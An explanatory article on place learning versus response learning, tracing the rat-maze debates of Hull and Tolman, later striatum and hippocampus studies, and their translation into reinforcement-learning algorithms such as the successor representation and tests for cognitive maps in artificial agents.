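# Place learning and response learning in artificial navigation and planning agents

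## What were place and response learning, and why ask about them in artificial agents?

Place learning and response learning are two ways of learning to reach a goal. An animal that has learned a place knows where the goal is and can head for it from a starting point it has never used. An animal that has learned a response knows which action to take at a given cue or step, such as turning right at a junction, regardless of the surrounding layout. On a familiar route, both produce the same behavior. In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists argued over which kind of learning occurs when a rat learns a maze, and neuroscientists later used the same mazes to find out which parts of the brain support each.

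Researchers now ask the same question about artificial agents, such as programs that learn to navigate a simulated building, play a board game or continue a list of street directions. Such a program may do well because it has formed a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places are related that it can use to choose routes, including new ones. It may instead have stored many routes and local rules. The difference has little effect on performance until the starting point or the surroundings change.

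### Habits and expectations

Clark Hull gave the fullest account of maze running as habit in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his theory, learning consists of bonds between stimuli and responses. A hungry rat reaches a junction, turns right and finds food. Eating reduces its hunger, which strengthens the bond between the sight and feel of the junction and the right turn. The likelihood of the turn on a later run depends on the strength of the habit and on the animal's drive, here hunger. After enough repetitions, the junction triggers the turn automatically, even when the drive is low. The rat never needs to know where the food is. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that Hull distrusted terms such as purpose and expectation, and advised psychologists to picture the animal as a "completely self-maintaining robot".

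Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought this left out most of what a rat learns. He believed the rat learns how the things it meets are related, for example that an alley leads to a certain corner and that food lies beyond that corner. These relations form expectations and, on a larger scale, a map, and the rat uses both to choose its movements. Both men had at first admired John Watson's behaviourism but had come to find it too crude.

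Scholars dispute how close Tolman's "map" was to the modern notion. Philosophers and psychologists usually read his 1948 article on cognitive maps as an early appeal to representations inside the animal. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading, shaped by later psychology, badly distorts the text.

### Three tasks in one maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested the two theories against each other in a plus-shaped maze. The rat started from the south or the north arm and found food in the east or the west arm.

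In the place task, the food is always in the same arm, such as the east arm. A rat coming from the south must turn right to reach it and a rat coming from the north must turn left, so a rat that always turns the same way fails on half the trials. In the response task, the experimenters move the food so that the same turn always leads to it. If that turn is a right, the food is in the east arm when the rat comes from the south and in the west arm when it comes from the north, so a rat that always goes to the same arm fails on half the trials. The place task therefore calls for an allocentric description of the goal, relative to the room, and the response task for an egocentric one, relative to the rat's body.

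The experimenters assumed that the task rats learned faster would involve the more natural kind of learning. The rats learned the place task much faster, and the experimenters concluded that rats can learn both dispositions, but that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than making right turns.

Hugh Blodgett, who had taken his doctorate under Tolman, was not persuaded. In 1947, he and McCutchan designed a third version, now known as the dual-solution task, in which either kind of learning works. The rat always starts from the same arm, and the food is always in the same place. If the rat starts from the south and turns right into the east arm, it may have learned "go east" or "turn right", and we can't tell which from its speed or errors.

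A probe trial can distinguish place learning from response learning. In the version most laboratories now use, the experimenter starts the trained rat from the north, facing south, so that west is on its right. If the rat turns right, as it did in training, it ends in the west arm, where it has never found food, and the experimenter counts it as a response learner. If it turns left, a turn it never needed in training, it reaches the east arm and counts as a place learner.

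Blodgett and McCutchan used a slightly different probe. They kept the surroundings plain except for one reflective disc, ten inches across, which they moved to the other side of the room for the probe. Rats that had steered by the disc should have followed it to the opposite arm, but most made their old turn, the reverse of what the Berkeley result would suggest.

Goodman points out that with only one landmark, running towards it is arguably a stimulus-response habit too, so the "place learners" in that study may not have learned a place at all. Later experimenters therefore filled the room with objects and moved the rat rather than the cues. The original place task has a similar flaw. A rat could in principle solve it without a map by learning two habits, a right turn at the view from the south arm and a left turn at the view from the north arm.

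Current versions of the task rule out some other ways of solving the maze. Goodman and Packard (2015), in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness*, trained rats in a room with posters, a door, a cabinet and a table in view, and rotated the whole maze 90 degrees after every two trials so that the rats could not rely on marks on a particular arm.

### Why neither side won

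Over a decade, some plus-maze studies supported place learning and others supported response learning. Frank Restle reviewed them in 1957 and concluded that a rat uses whatever relevant cues it has, and is by nature neither a place learner nor a response learner. How much each kind of cue counts depends on how much of it the situation supplies and on what the animal can sense. Restle thought more attempts at a decisive experiment would be "fruitless", and few psychologists made any.

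Goodman brings together old and modern findings on when animals favour place or response learning, and three conditions stand out. Rats mostly go to the same place after little training, but most repeat the same turn after long training. Place learning is also more common in rooms with plenty to see than in bare rooms. Adding objects to the room slows rats down on the response task, presumably because they keep returning to where they last ate. Stress from restraint, the smell of a predator or an anxiety-causing drug makes animals more likely to use response learning.

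The time between trials also matters. Rats learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart, and responses faster when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart. Place learning doesn't always come before response learning, as it usually does. In water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform, several studies found no early preference or found that response learning came first. Goodman suggests that the stress of swimming may partly explain this.

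Tolman anticipated some of this in 1948, when he distinguished narrow strip-maps from broad, comprehensive ones. A strip-map links the animal's position to the goal by a single path. A broad map covers more of the surroundings, so the animal can still find a suitable route if it starts from somewhere else or its usual path is gone. The two lead to different behaviour only when something changes. Tolman thought that narrow maps were favoured by brain damage, too few cues in the environment, too many repetitions of the original path, and overly strong motivation or frustration. Later experiments on the brain bore out the first of these conditions, and later findings on bare rooms, overtraining and stress closely match the other three.

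The strip-map also makes the distinction between place and response learning less sharp. If response learning amounts to having a very narrow map, then the two lie at opposite ends of a scale, and the useful question about an animal is how much can change before its knowledge no longer helps it navigate.

### Learning without reward, and shortcuts

Two other kinds of experiment provided much of the evidence for maps. The first tested latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. If only reward strengthens a habit, a rat that wanders through a maze without finding food should learn little about the way to the end.

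Blodgett tested this in 1929 by running three groups of rats through a six-unit maze, one trial a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third and the last from the seventh. Rats that had not yet found food in the maze kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn almost nothing, but their errors dropped steeply right after their first meal there. Tolman and Honzik saw the same sudden drop in a 14-unit maze when they introduced food on the eleventh day.

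Tolman thought the best demonstration came from the rival laboratory of Kenneth Spence, a leading stimulus-response theorist. Spence and Lippitt put water at the end of the right arm of a Y-shaped maze and food at the end of the left. For seven days they let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run to both ends. The only reward was a return to the living cage, whichever arm the rats took. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right. Because both arms had led to the same reward in training, a difference in reward cannot explain the choice.

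Latent learning shows that rats can learn facts about a maze without a reward. Tolman accepted that it reveals little about whether they learn the maze's layout, because a rat could learn which alleys are dead ends one by one and never relate them to each other. He turned to shortcuts for evidence of broad maps.

The sunburst experiment, also from 1946, used 56 rats. They learned to cross a round table and follow a raised runway through several right-angled bends to food. The experimenters then blocked the runway and added a fan of new paths leading off the table. The rats tried the first few inches of nearly all the new paths, then most often chose the one that ended about four inches in front of where the entrance to the food box had been.

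In a follow-up, Ritchie trained 50 rats on a T-shaped maze, then turned the starting path and table through 180 degrees so that the rats set out from the opposite side of the room. Of the 42 that chose a path, most took one that led to the correct side of the room, though not to the exact spot. Tolman took this to mean that their maps were broader than strips but not precise.

The sunburst result now looks doubtful. A desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room and the only deliberate visual cue, so a rat that had merely learned to run towards the light could have picked much the same path. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the experiment replicates poorly and offers little evidence of shortcutting. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018) tested people in a virtual version. It blocked the old route and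 offered eighteen new ones, with the light in place, with the light moved or with no distinctive light. The study did not find the shortcutting expected from the original result.

An animal can take a reliable shortcut without using a map. Bennett (1996), in *Do animals have cognitive maps?*, noted that researchers were using the term "cognitive map" in at least two senses. For Tolman, and later for the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, it is a memory of landmarks that lets an animal take new shortcuts. For the psychologist Randy Gallistel, it is any representation of space that an animal has. Bennett argued that nobody had conclusively shown a map in the first, more demanding sense in any animal, because a simpler explanation of the shortcut was always available. The animal might recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle. Or it might use path integration, adding up its own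 movements to keep track of the rough direction and distance back to a known point. Bennett advised researchers to stop using the term.

Few researchers took the advice, and the evidence has improved somewhat. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, knew of only three studies that had ruled out path integration, but in all three the animals clearly took new routes. They do not take this as proof of a map, and propose a mechanism that combines path integration with learned associations. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses a study that tracked fruit bats from their first flight and recorded new shortcuts inside and outside their home ranges. Miller says this meets an important criterion for a map, but notes that after more than seventy years the most common question in the field is still whether animals have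 maps at all. A new route is therefore good evidence that an animal is not following a memorised sequence of turns, but much weaker evidence about what it uses instead.

### Two kinds of memory in one brain

Neuroscientists returned to the plus-maze when they began to suspect that different parts of the brain support different kinds of memory. The maze is a good way to test this because the place and response tasks require the same senses, movements and appetite. If damage to one region impairs performance on only one of the tasks, it has probably affected the kind of memory that task requires.

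Packard and McGaugh (1996) ran the best-known of these experiments, which Packard describes in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. Rats learned the dual-solution task over seven days, always from the same start, and then had a probe trial from the opposite arm. They trained for another seven days and had a second probe on day 16. Shortly before each probe, the experimenters injected either an inactive solution or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nearby tissue, into the hippocampus or the caudate-putamen. The caudate-putamen is the rat's dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in habits and movement.

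| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive solution, either region | Mostly place | Mostly response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | Place learning no longer expressed | Mostly response |
| Lidocaine in the dorsal striatum | Mostly place | Mostly place |

With practice, untreated rats shifted from place learning to response learning. The surprising result is in the bottom right cell. By day 16 the rats were acting out of habit, yet when their striatum was silenced they went to the correct place again. They still remembered the place after a week in which that memory no longer guided their behavior. In a later experiment, Packard injected glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus were still place learners on day 16, while rats injected in the striatum were already response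 learners on day 8.

Studies using single-solution tasks support the same conclusion. According to Goodman, damage to the hippocampus slows rats on the place task but spares the response task, while damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum does the opposite. Losing the hippocampus sometimes speeds up response learning, which suggests that the two systems can compete. Both kinds of learning can also develop together. *Place versus response learning revisited* trained rats on a radial maze where both solutions worked, then tested each separately, and found strong learning of both kinds in the same well-trained animals.

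The timing of the shift is less dependable than textbook accounts suggest. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* (2018) tested 12 rats with probes on days 8 and 16 of a similar task. Place and response strategies were equally common on both days, although eight of the rats had changed strategy in between. This sample is too small to overturn the earlier result, but the finding is a reason not to treat eight days of training as a sign of place learning.

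The two memories also differ in what can undo them. Goodman and Packard tried two ways of undoing what their rats had learned. Some rats ran to an empty food cup until they gave up. Instead of letting the others run, the experimenters shut them in the formerly rewarded arm with the empty cup for a minute at a time, ten times a day for three days. Running to the empty cup undid both kinds of learning. Confinement undid place learning but had no effect on rats trained to turn left, even in a further group given twice as many sessions. This makes sense if a habit of turning left includes no belief about that arm that an empty cup could correct.

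### From rats to networks

The artificial agents are neural networks, which compute their outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a camera image or a few words, enters as numbers and passes through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the values it receives and passes on the result. The last layer produces an action or a prediction, and training adjusts the weights until this output improves. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. They change from moment to moment and are the closest counterpart to the firing of a rat's neurons.

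In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes and remembers into an action. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Hull's hungry rat fits this description fairly well. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, model Packard and McGaugh's rats in these terms. They liken response learning to model-free learning, in which the agent stores how good each action has proved but does not work out where the action leads.

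An agent often cannot tell where it is from a single view of a corridor, so many navigation agents use a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one time step to the next as a memory. That memory could hold an estimate of the agent's position, updated with each movement, or a count of the turns it has completed from a fixed list.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, works on sequences. For each item, it draws information from earlier items, and training determines which of them matter and how. Developers usually start with next-token prediction, in which they cut text into small pieces, called tokens, and train the network to predict each token from those before it. Researchers have also trained transformers on lists of board-game moves and on turn-by-turn directions, without showing them a board or a street map. A network trained on game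 moves might keep track of the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. It might instead rely on which moves tend to follow which.

Like the rat in the dual-solution task, all of these systems can learn either of two strategies that reach the same reward. Suppose that an agent always starts in the south arm of a simulated plus-maze and collects its reward in the east arm. Depending on its weights, its policy might be to locate the reward and steer towards it, or to turn right at the junction. Both policies earn the maximum training score, so we can't tell from the score which one the agent has learned, though the design of the network or the course of training may make one more likely.

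Experimenters can start the agent from the north, as they did with the rat, but they have some advantages over Tolman. They can freeze the weights so that the agent doesn't learn from the probe trial, and they can repeat the trial thousands of times on identical copies. They can record every activation and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the agent's position from them. They can also perform a causal intervention, in which they change chosen activations and check whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. This is similar to the lidocaine injection but more precise. However, a network has no parts already identified in the way the rat's hippocampus and striatum are, so experimenters have to find out which parts to examine.

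Packard and McGaugh's rats also show why reading the activations is not enough. On day 16 most of the rats turned the wrong way, even though they still had a usable memory of where the food was and a good enough recording might have revealed it.

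## How do the two kinds of learning translate into algorithms?

In reinforcement learning, a situation such as standing at a junction is a state, and a turn is an action that leads to another state. Algorithms differ in the information they store for choosing actions, and this determines what an agent has to relearn when the food loses its appeal or is blocked by a wall.

### Storing the value of each action

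The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the present state, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, food worth 1 that lies three steps away adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate values for the best policy can act optimally just by picking the highest-valued action in each state.

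A model-free agent learns these values by trial and error, often with a temporal-difference update. After each step, it compares its old estimate with a better-informed one, made up of the reward it has just collected and the discounted value of the best action in the state it has reached, s′. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The agent then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the fraction:

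Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

A track has four states in a row, with food worth 1 in the last. The agent can only run forward until it reaches the food. After enough training, the four values settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The experimenter then halves the food. The table shows what happens if α is 1, so each new estimate completely replaces the old one.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 (food) |
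|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After run 3 | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After run 4 | 0.3645 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

On the first run, the agent has already left the first three states when it finds the smaller portion, so only the last value changes. Each later run corrects the value of one more state. Some versions of the algorithm keep a record of recently visited states and update several of them at once, so they need fewer runs, but the agent still has to run the track. If the experimenter puts the agent down next to the food and lets it eat there a hundred times, the value of the first state remains 0.729.

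Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) stress in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that this is a difference in kind, not speed. In general, a model-free learner must experience a path from the starting state to the changed reward before its choice at the start can change.

Psychologists have tested for habit in a similar way since the 1980s. In outcome devaluation, they make a reward less desirable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill of the food or by making it ill after eating. They then check whether the animal still performs the action that used to earn the food. They give no food during the test, so the animal cannot learn from the test that its action now leads to something unwanted. As Goodman explains, researchers call the behaviour habitual if it persists and goal-directed if it stops. A purely model-free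 agent should keep performing the action.

### Planning with a model

A model-based agent stores how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how much reward each state holds. It calculates values from this information when it needs them. If it learns that the food on the track is now worth 0.5, it changes that one number and works backwards, getting 0.45, 0.405 and finally 0.3645 for the first state, before taking a step.

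One way to do the calculation is value iteration. The agent guesses a value for every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest sum of reward and discounted future value that any action offers, until the values stop changing. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations* that the computation in each round grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Tree search reduces the computation by considering possible futures only from the agent's current state. Both methods take time when the agent makes a choice, whereas a model-free agent just looks up a stored value.

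### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed a compromise in 1993. The successor representation is a table, M(s,s′), of how often an agent that starts in state s can expect to visit each state s′, with later visits discounted. For an agent that always runs forward on the track, the table is:

| Starting from | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
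| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent is in state 1 now, so that visit counts in full. It will reach state 2 one step later, which counts 0.9, and so on. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting from the next state, so their first row would be 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81.)

To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward in the corresponding state and adds up the results:

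V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

Only state 4 holds food, so the value of state 1 is 0.729 × 1 = 0.729. When the experimenter halves the food, the agent changes R for state 4 to 0.5 and recalculates the value of state 1 as 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.3645. The agent only has to experience the smaller portion at state 4 and doesn't have to run the track again.

The method works because the rewards can be factored out of the sum that gives each state's value, as *Reward Bases* (2024) shows. If the matrix T holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy and r lists the states' rewards, the values are r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, which equals (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r. The part in brackets is M, which contains no rewards and so stays the same when they change.

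An agent can learn M with the same kind of update as before, but with one prediction error for every possible future state. After moving from s to s′, it shifts row s towards γ times row s′, plus 1 in the entry for s itself. This requires no reward, so an agent can learn M while wandering through an empty maze and use it as soon as food appears, which may explain latent learning. Russek and colleagues tested this by letting a simulated agent explore a maze at random, then placing it repeatedly at a new reward. When returned to the start, the agent took the shortest path on the first trial, which an agent with ordinary stored values could not do even when it could look one step ahead.

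### When a wall goes up

Suppose the agent also knows a side path that takes five steps from state 1 to the food, so that path is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With the food back to its full value of 1, the straight track is worth 0.729 and is the better choice. The experimenter now builds a wall between states 3 and 4 and places the agent in state 3 until it learns that it can't get through.

This experience corrects the third row of the table. The first row still gives 0.729 for state 4, because it stores the total expected visits and not the steps that produce them. When the agent returns to state 1, it still chooses the blocked track over the side path. The earlier rows can't change until the agent runs the track again. A planner would change one transition in its model, recalculate and take the side path. Russek and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated version of Tolman's detour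 problem.

The table can give wrong values even when the layout stays the same, because it depends on the policy the agent followed while learning. Suppose a trained agent never enters a side branch. The entries for that branch in the first state's row are then close to zero. If the agent later finds a large reward at the end of the branch, multiplying the reward by an entry near zero adds almost nothing to the first state's value. For this reason, the agent in a maze simulation by Russek and colleagues kept heading for the old, smaller reward.

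One remedy was to store the individual transitions and recompute M before each choice. This solved the wall problem but not the new-reward problem, because the recomputed table was still based on the old policy. The other remedy was replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and learns from them again between trials, assuming that it would now take the best action in each state. With 10,000 replayed steps, the agent solved both problems. With too little replay, it could still adjust to a changed reward, but not to a wall or to a reward off its usual route.

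This dependence on past behaviour might be a good feature in a model of animals. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) discusses experiments in which rats benefited more from exploring a maze if each exploration ended where the food would later be. In the paper's simulations, an agent with a successor representation also learned faster after exploration that ended at the future goal than after random, misdirected or no exploration.

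How well an agent adapts also depends on how it uses the table. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) separated the part of an agent that estimates values from the part that stores action tendencies, then swapped the locations of a reward and a punishment. Agents adapted best when they used the successor representation only for values. When they used it only for action tendencies, 148 of 500 sessions ended before the agent had reached the new reward location 20 times, compared with at most five for any other arrangement. A successor representation alone therefore does not make an agent flexible, because it can also serve as the input to a habit.

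People show a milder form of the same weakness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a test in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and choose between the two opening stimuli. Geerts and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust better when the rewards change than when the transitions change, as a successor representation would predict.

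### Two learners in one agent

Geerts and colleagues combined a model-free learner and a successor learner in a single simulated agent. They intended the first to represent the outer part of the rat's dorsal striatum and the second the dorsal hippocampus.

The model-free learner receives an egocentric description of its surroundings from simulated landmark cells. Each cell responds most when a particular landmark is at a certain distance and in a certain direction from the agent, such as nearby on the left. Each cell is connected to every possible heading, which is also defined relative to the agent's body. The agent calculates a heading's value by multiplying each cell's activity by the strength of its connection to that heading and adding the results. It adjusts the connection strengths using the temporal-difference error.

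The successor learner receives an allocentric description from simulated place cells, which respond to locations in the room. It learns M and a separate list of rewards, R, and multiplies them to get the value of each location. It then assigns each movement the value of the location it leads to in one step.

An arbitrator decides how much each learner counts. It keeps a running average of each learner's recent errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. For the model-free learner these are errors in predicting reward, and for the successor learner they are errors in predicting which states come next. A low average means high reliability. The arbitrator adjusts the successor learner's share of control, P, which lies between 0 and 1:

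change in P = a(1 − P) − bP

The rate a falls as the model-free learner becomes more reliable, and b falls as the successor learner becomes more reliable. P therefore moves towards whichever learner has recently predicted better, with a built-in bias towards the model-free learner because it needs less computation. The agent uses these shares to average the two learners' action values, then chooses an action. Because it averages values rather than movements, it doesn't head straight on when one learner favours left and the other right.

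### What the model reproduces

In the plus-maze, the simulated agent shifts from place to response learning, as Packard and McGaugh's rats did. Geerts and colleagues assume that the rats had explored the maze before training, so the successor learner begins with a useful table and controls most early choices. As training continues, the model-free learner's errors shrink and it comes to control most choices. Partly switching off either learner reproduces the effects of lidocaine.

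This result depends partly on the starting assumptions, since the agent begins with a ready-made table and a preference for the learner that needs less computation. Real animals also sometimes show the reverse order. Asem and Holland, in *Immediate response strategy and shift to place strategy in submerged T-maze* (2013), found it in rats escaping from water, but rats given food in the same apparatus showed the usual order. The arbitration rule depends only on prediction errors and the amount of computation, so it does not obviously explain why escape and food should produce different orders.

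In the second task, a water maze, the experimenters moved the hidden platform at the start of each four-trial session, along with a landmark that always stood at the same distance and direction from it. Rats with hippocampal damage did better than intact rats on the first trial of a session, because the intact rats lingered where the platform had been. The damaged rats improved little within a session, but they did improve from one session to the next. The simulated agent showed the same pattern when Geerts and colleagues removed its successor learner. The relation between landmark and platform never changed, so stored egocentric values were still correct after the move, while the allocentric reward list was out of date. Place learning is therefore not always more flexible than response learning, because which one adapts better depends on what stays the same when the environment changes.

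The third result concerns devaluation. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, trained rats on the dual-solution task with chocolate pellets as the reward. The 24 rats that learned it each had two probe trials from the opposite arm, one after an hour of free access to the pellets and one after an hour with their ordinary food. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the trained place and 10 made the trained turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn.

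In the model, eating the pellets lowers the food's value in the successor learner's reward list. That learner then assigns the trained arm little more value than the alternatives. The stored value of the turn stays the same, so it largely determines the choice. The rats could also have been avoiding a place where they expected unwanted food. Kosaki and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the rats had shown no strong preference for the place beforehand and did not run significantly more slowly after eating the pellets.

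In a second experiment, rats with hippocampal damage mostly made the trained turn whether or not they had eaten the pellets. Intact rats in the same experiment, in a room with more prominent landmarks, mostly went to the trained place in both cases but took longer after eating the pellets. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that the intact rats had learned too little about the turn to rely on it instead.

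The model also handles a task without navigation. People choose one of two symbols, then make a second choice that may earn a reward. Each symbol usually leads to one particular second choice, but 30% of the time it leads to another. After a reward that followed the rarer transition, a model-free learner repeats its first choice, while a planner switches because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the rewarded option. People do some of both. The successor learner behaves like a planner here because the transitions never change. In healthy people, planning on this task correlates with memory for places relative to boundaries, and in the simulations it correlated with a similar measure of place memory.

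### Is place learning the same as planning?

These results make it tempting to equate place learning with model-based control and response learning with model-free control. Khamassi and Humphries (2012), in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, argue that the two distinctions are independent. Place and response learning differ in the kind of information they use, while model-based and model-free control differ in how they use it. All four combinations are possible:

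| | Stored values or action tendencies | Planning with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Allocentric places | At the centre of the maze, go east | Search a map for a route to the food |
| Egocentric cues | At the junction, turn right | Work out what will follow a turn towards the light |

An agent that has stored "at the centre, go east" would look like a place learner in the plus-maze, because it would still head east if it started from the north. If the food then lost its value, the agent would go east anyway, because it stores only an action for that place.

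Several models of the hippocampus work this way. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (2023) describes models that learn values or actions directly from place-cell activity and perform poorly when the goal or layout changes. Animals may behave similarly. Khamassi and Humphries describe rats that learned a location thoroughly and kept going there after the goal moved.

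The opposite combination is planning with egocentric cues. In *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, De Leonibus, Mele and colleagues (2011) trained mice for different lengths of time. They then devalued the food for the mice that made the trained turn on a probe trial. Devaluation made the mice less likely to repeat the turn after the shorter training but had no effect after much longer training, so the turn seemed to start out goal-directed and become a habit.

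Kosaki and colleagues question the first of these results. The mice were still being trained in the maze while the food was being paired with illness, so they could have found the now unpleasant food at the goal. Finding it there might have weakened the habit directly, without any planning.

A third distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop control. A rat that makes a memorised series of turns without checking its surroundings uses open-loop control, while one that turns right whenever it sees a particular card uses closed-loop control. Psychologists would call both response learning. The model-free learner of Geerts and colleagues is closed-loop because it uses its landmark cells at every step. A planner can work out a route and follow it without checking its surroundings, which is open-loop, or replan after every step, which is closed-loop.

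Geerts and colleagues paired allocentric input with the successor learner and egocentric input with the model-free learner because of what is known about the brain. They suggest the pairing makes sense because the layout of a large environment is stable, while bodily movements are already egocentric. They showed that this pairing can account for several experiments, but not that either learner requires its frame of reference.

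### Lesions that do not fit

Khamassi and Humphries review several studies in which damage to the outer dorsal striatum did not abolish response learning, which suggests that response learning does not depend on this region alone. In one study, rats with this damage failed to show response learning only when there were no cues outside the maze. In another, damage after training impaired both place and response learning.

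Khamassi and Humphries propose that the outer part supports model-free control and the inner part supports model-based control, whichever kind of information the animal uses. Some of the best support comes from De Leonibus and colleagues, who found that deactivating the inner part made the turns of briefly trained mice insensitive to devaluation. After long training, deactivating the outer part restored sensitivity. The result is still open to Kosaki and colleagues' objection about the devaluation procedure.

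In another study they review, rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a T-maze. Damage to the inner part impaired learning, but damage to the outer part did not. Khamassi and Humphries argue that the task needs at least a small model, because left and right are each rewarded about half the time. But a model-free learner could also solve it if its description of the current state included the last turn, so the task is better evidence of a need for memory than for planning.

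The hippocampus does not match planning exactly either. Rats with hippocampal damage usually still press a lever less when its reward loses value, which a planner without its model should not be able to do. Geerts and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus matters mainly when an animal must link several actions to reach an outcome, as in a maze, whereas a lever press requires only one link. *The little brain and the seahorse* (2023) describes a virtual navigation study in which the hippocampus was also active when people reproduced a sequence of body turns, so hippocampal activity alone does not identify a place learner.

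Even within the hippocampus, the division of labour is more complicated than in the model. In *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* (2024), rats navigated towards the more valuable goal zone in a virtual arena. Inactivating the dorsal region, where Geerts and colleagues place their successor learner, made the rats' routes less precise, but they still headed for the better zone. Inactivating the intermediate region made them travel almost aimlessly.

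Researchers have also not settled which algorithm animals use when they navigate flexibly. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) tested mice in rearrangeable mazes where the goal changed on every trial. The mice mostly chose turns that shortened the path through the maze to the goal, with a weaker tendency to head straight towards it. They showed some knowledge of a new maze in their first session. This behaviour is consistent with model-based control, but the study does not identify the mechanism.

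## Which tests separate a map from a habit in an artificial agent?

Behavioural tests of artificial agents extend the probe trial. Once an agent does well, experimenters change the starting point, the walls, the goal, the reward or the agent's movements. The table compares what an agent should do if it has stored an action for each view or step with what it should do if it plans with a map.

| Change | Agent with stored responses | Agent that plans with a map |
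|---|---|---|
| New starting point | Repeats its trained turns, or goes wrong at unfamiliar views | Heads for the goal |
| Newly opened shortcut | Keeps to the old route | Takes the shortcut once it knows about the opening |
| Blocked path | Keeps trying the old route | Takes the next-best route once it knows about the barrier |
| Moved goal | Goes to the old location | Goes to the new location once it knows where that is |
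| Changed reward | Acts as before | Changes its choice as soon as it knows the new value |
| Forced or repeated actions | Gets lost if it is following a fixed list of turns | Corrects its course |

### Where the behavioural tests are ambiguous

Starting an agent from a new point is a weak test for most artificial agents, because developers usually begin each training episode at a random point. An agent that has stored good turns for thousands of views will probably have one that suits a new view that falls between them. The test is harder if developers exclude a whole region from the training starts and then start the agent there. Even then, an agent that has stored only a compass direction for each place will succeed if it soon reaches places it knows.

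Shortcut tests need more safeguards. *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* sets four conditions for a truly novel route. The animal must take it on the first attempt, must never have been rewarded for the same behaviour, must see no cue that it associates with the goal, and must not be able to find the way by path integration alone. Many apparent shortcuts don't meet these conditions. According to *Navigation outside of the box*, rats in closed-tunnel mazes mostly take a shortcut only if they have already walked it while exploring.

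*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* describes a more demanding test. Mice used path integration to learn the way from their home cage to one food site and later to another. They could then take a path between the two sites that had never earned them food. Path integration would take a mouse back to its cage, but to go straight from one site to the other, the mouse must also combine two remembered locations.

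Failing to take a shortcut is weak evidence that an agent lacks a map. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* counts 47 experiments with sunburst mazes, and the animals or people chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they favoured a path next to the blocked one. Yet in a virtual version for people, groups that did not favour the shortcut could point to the goal as accurately as the group that took it most often.

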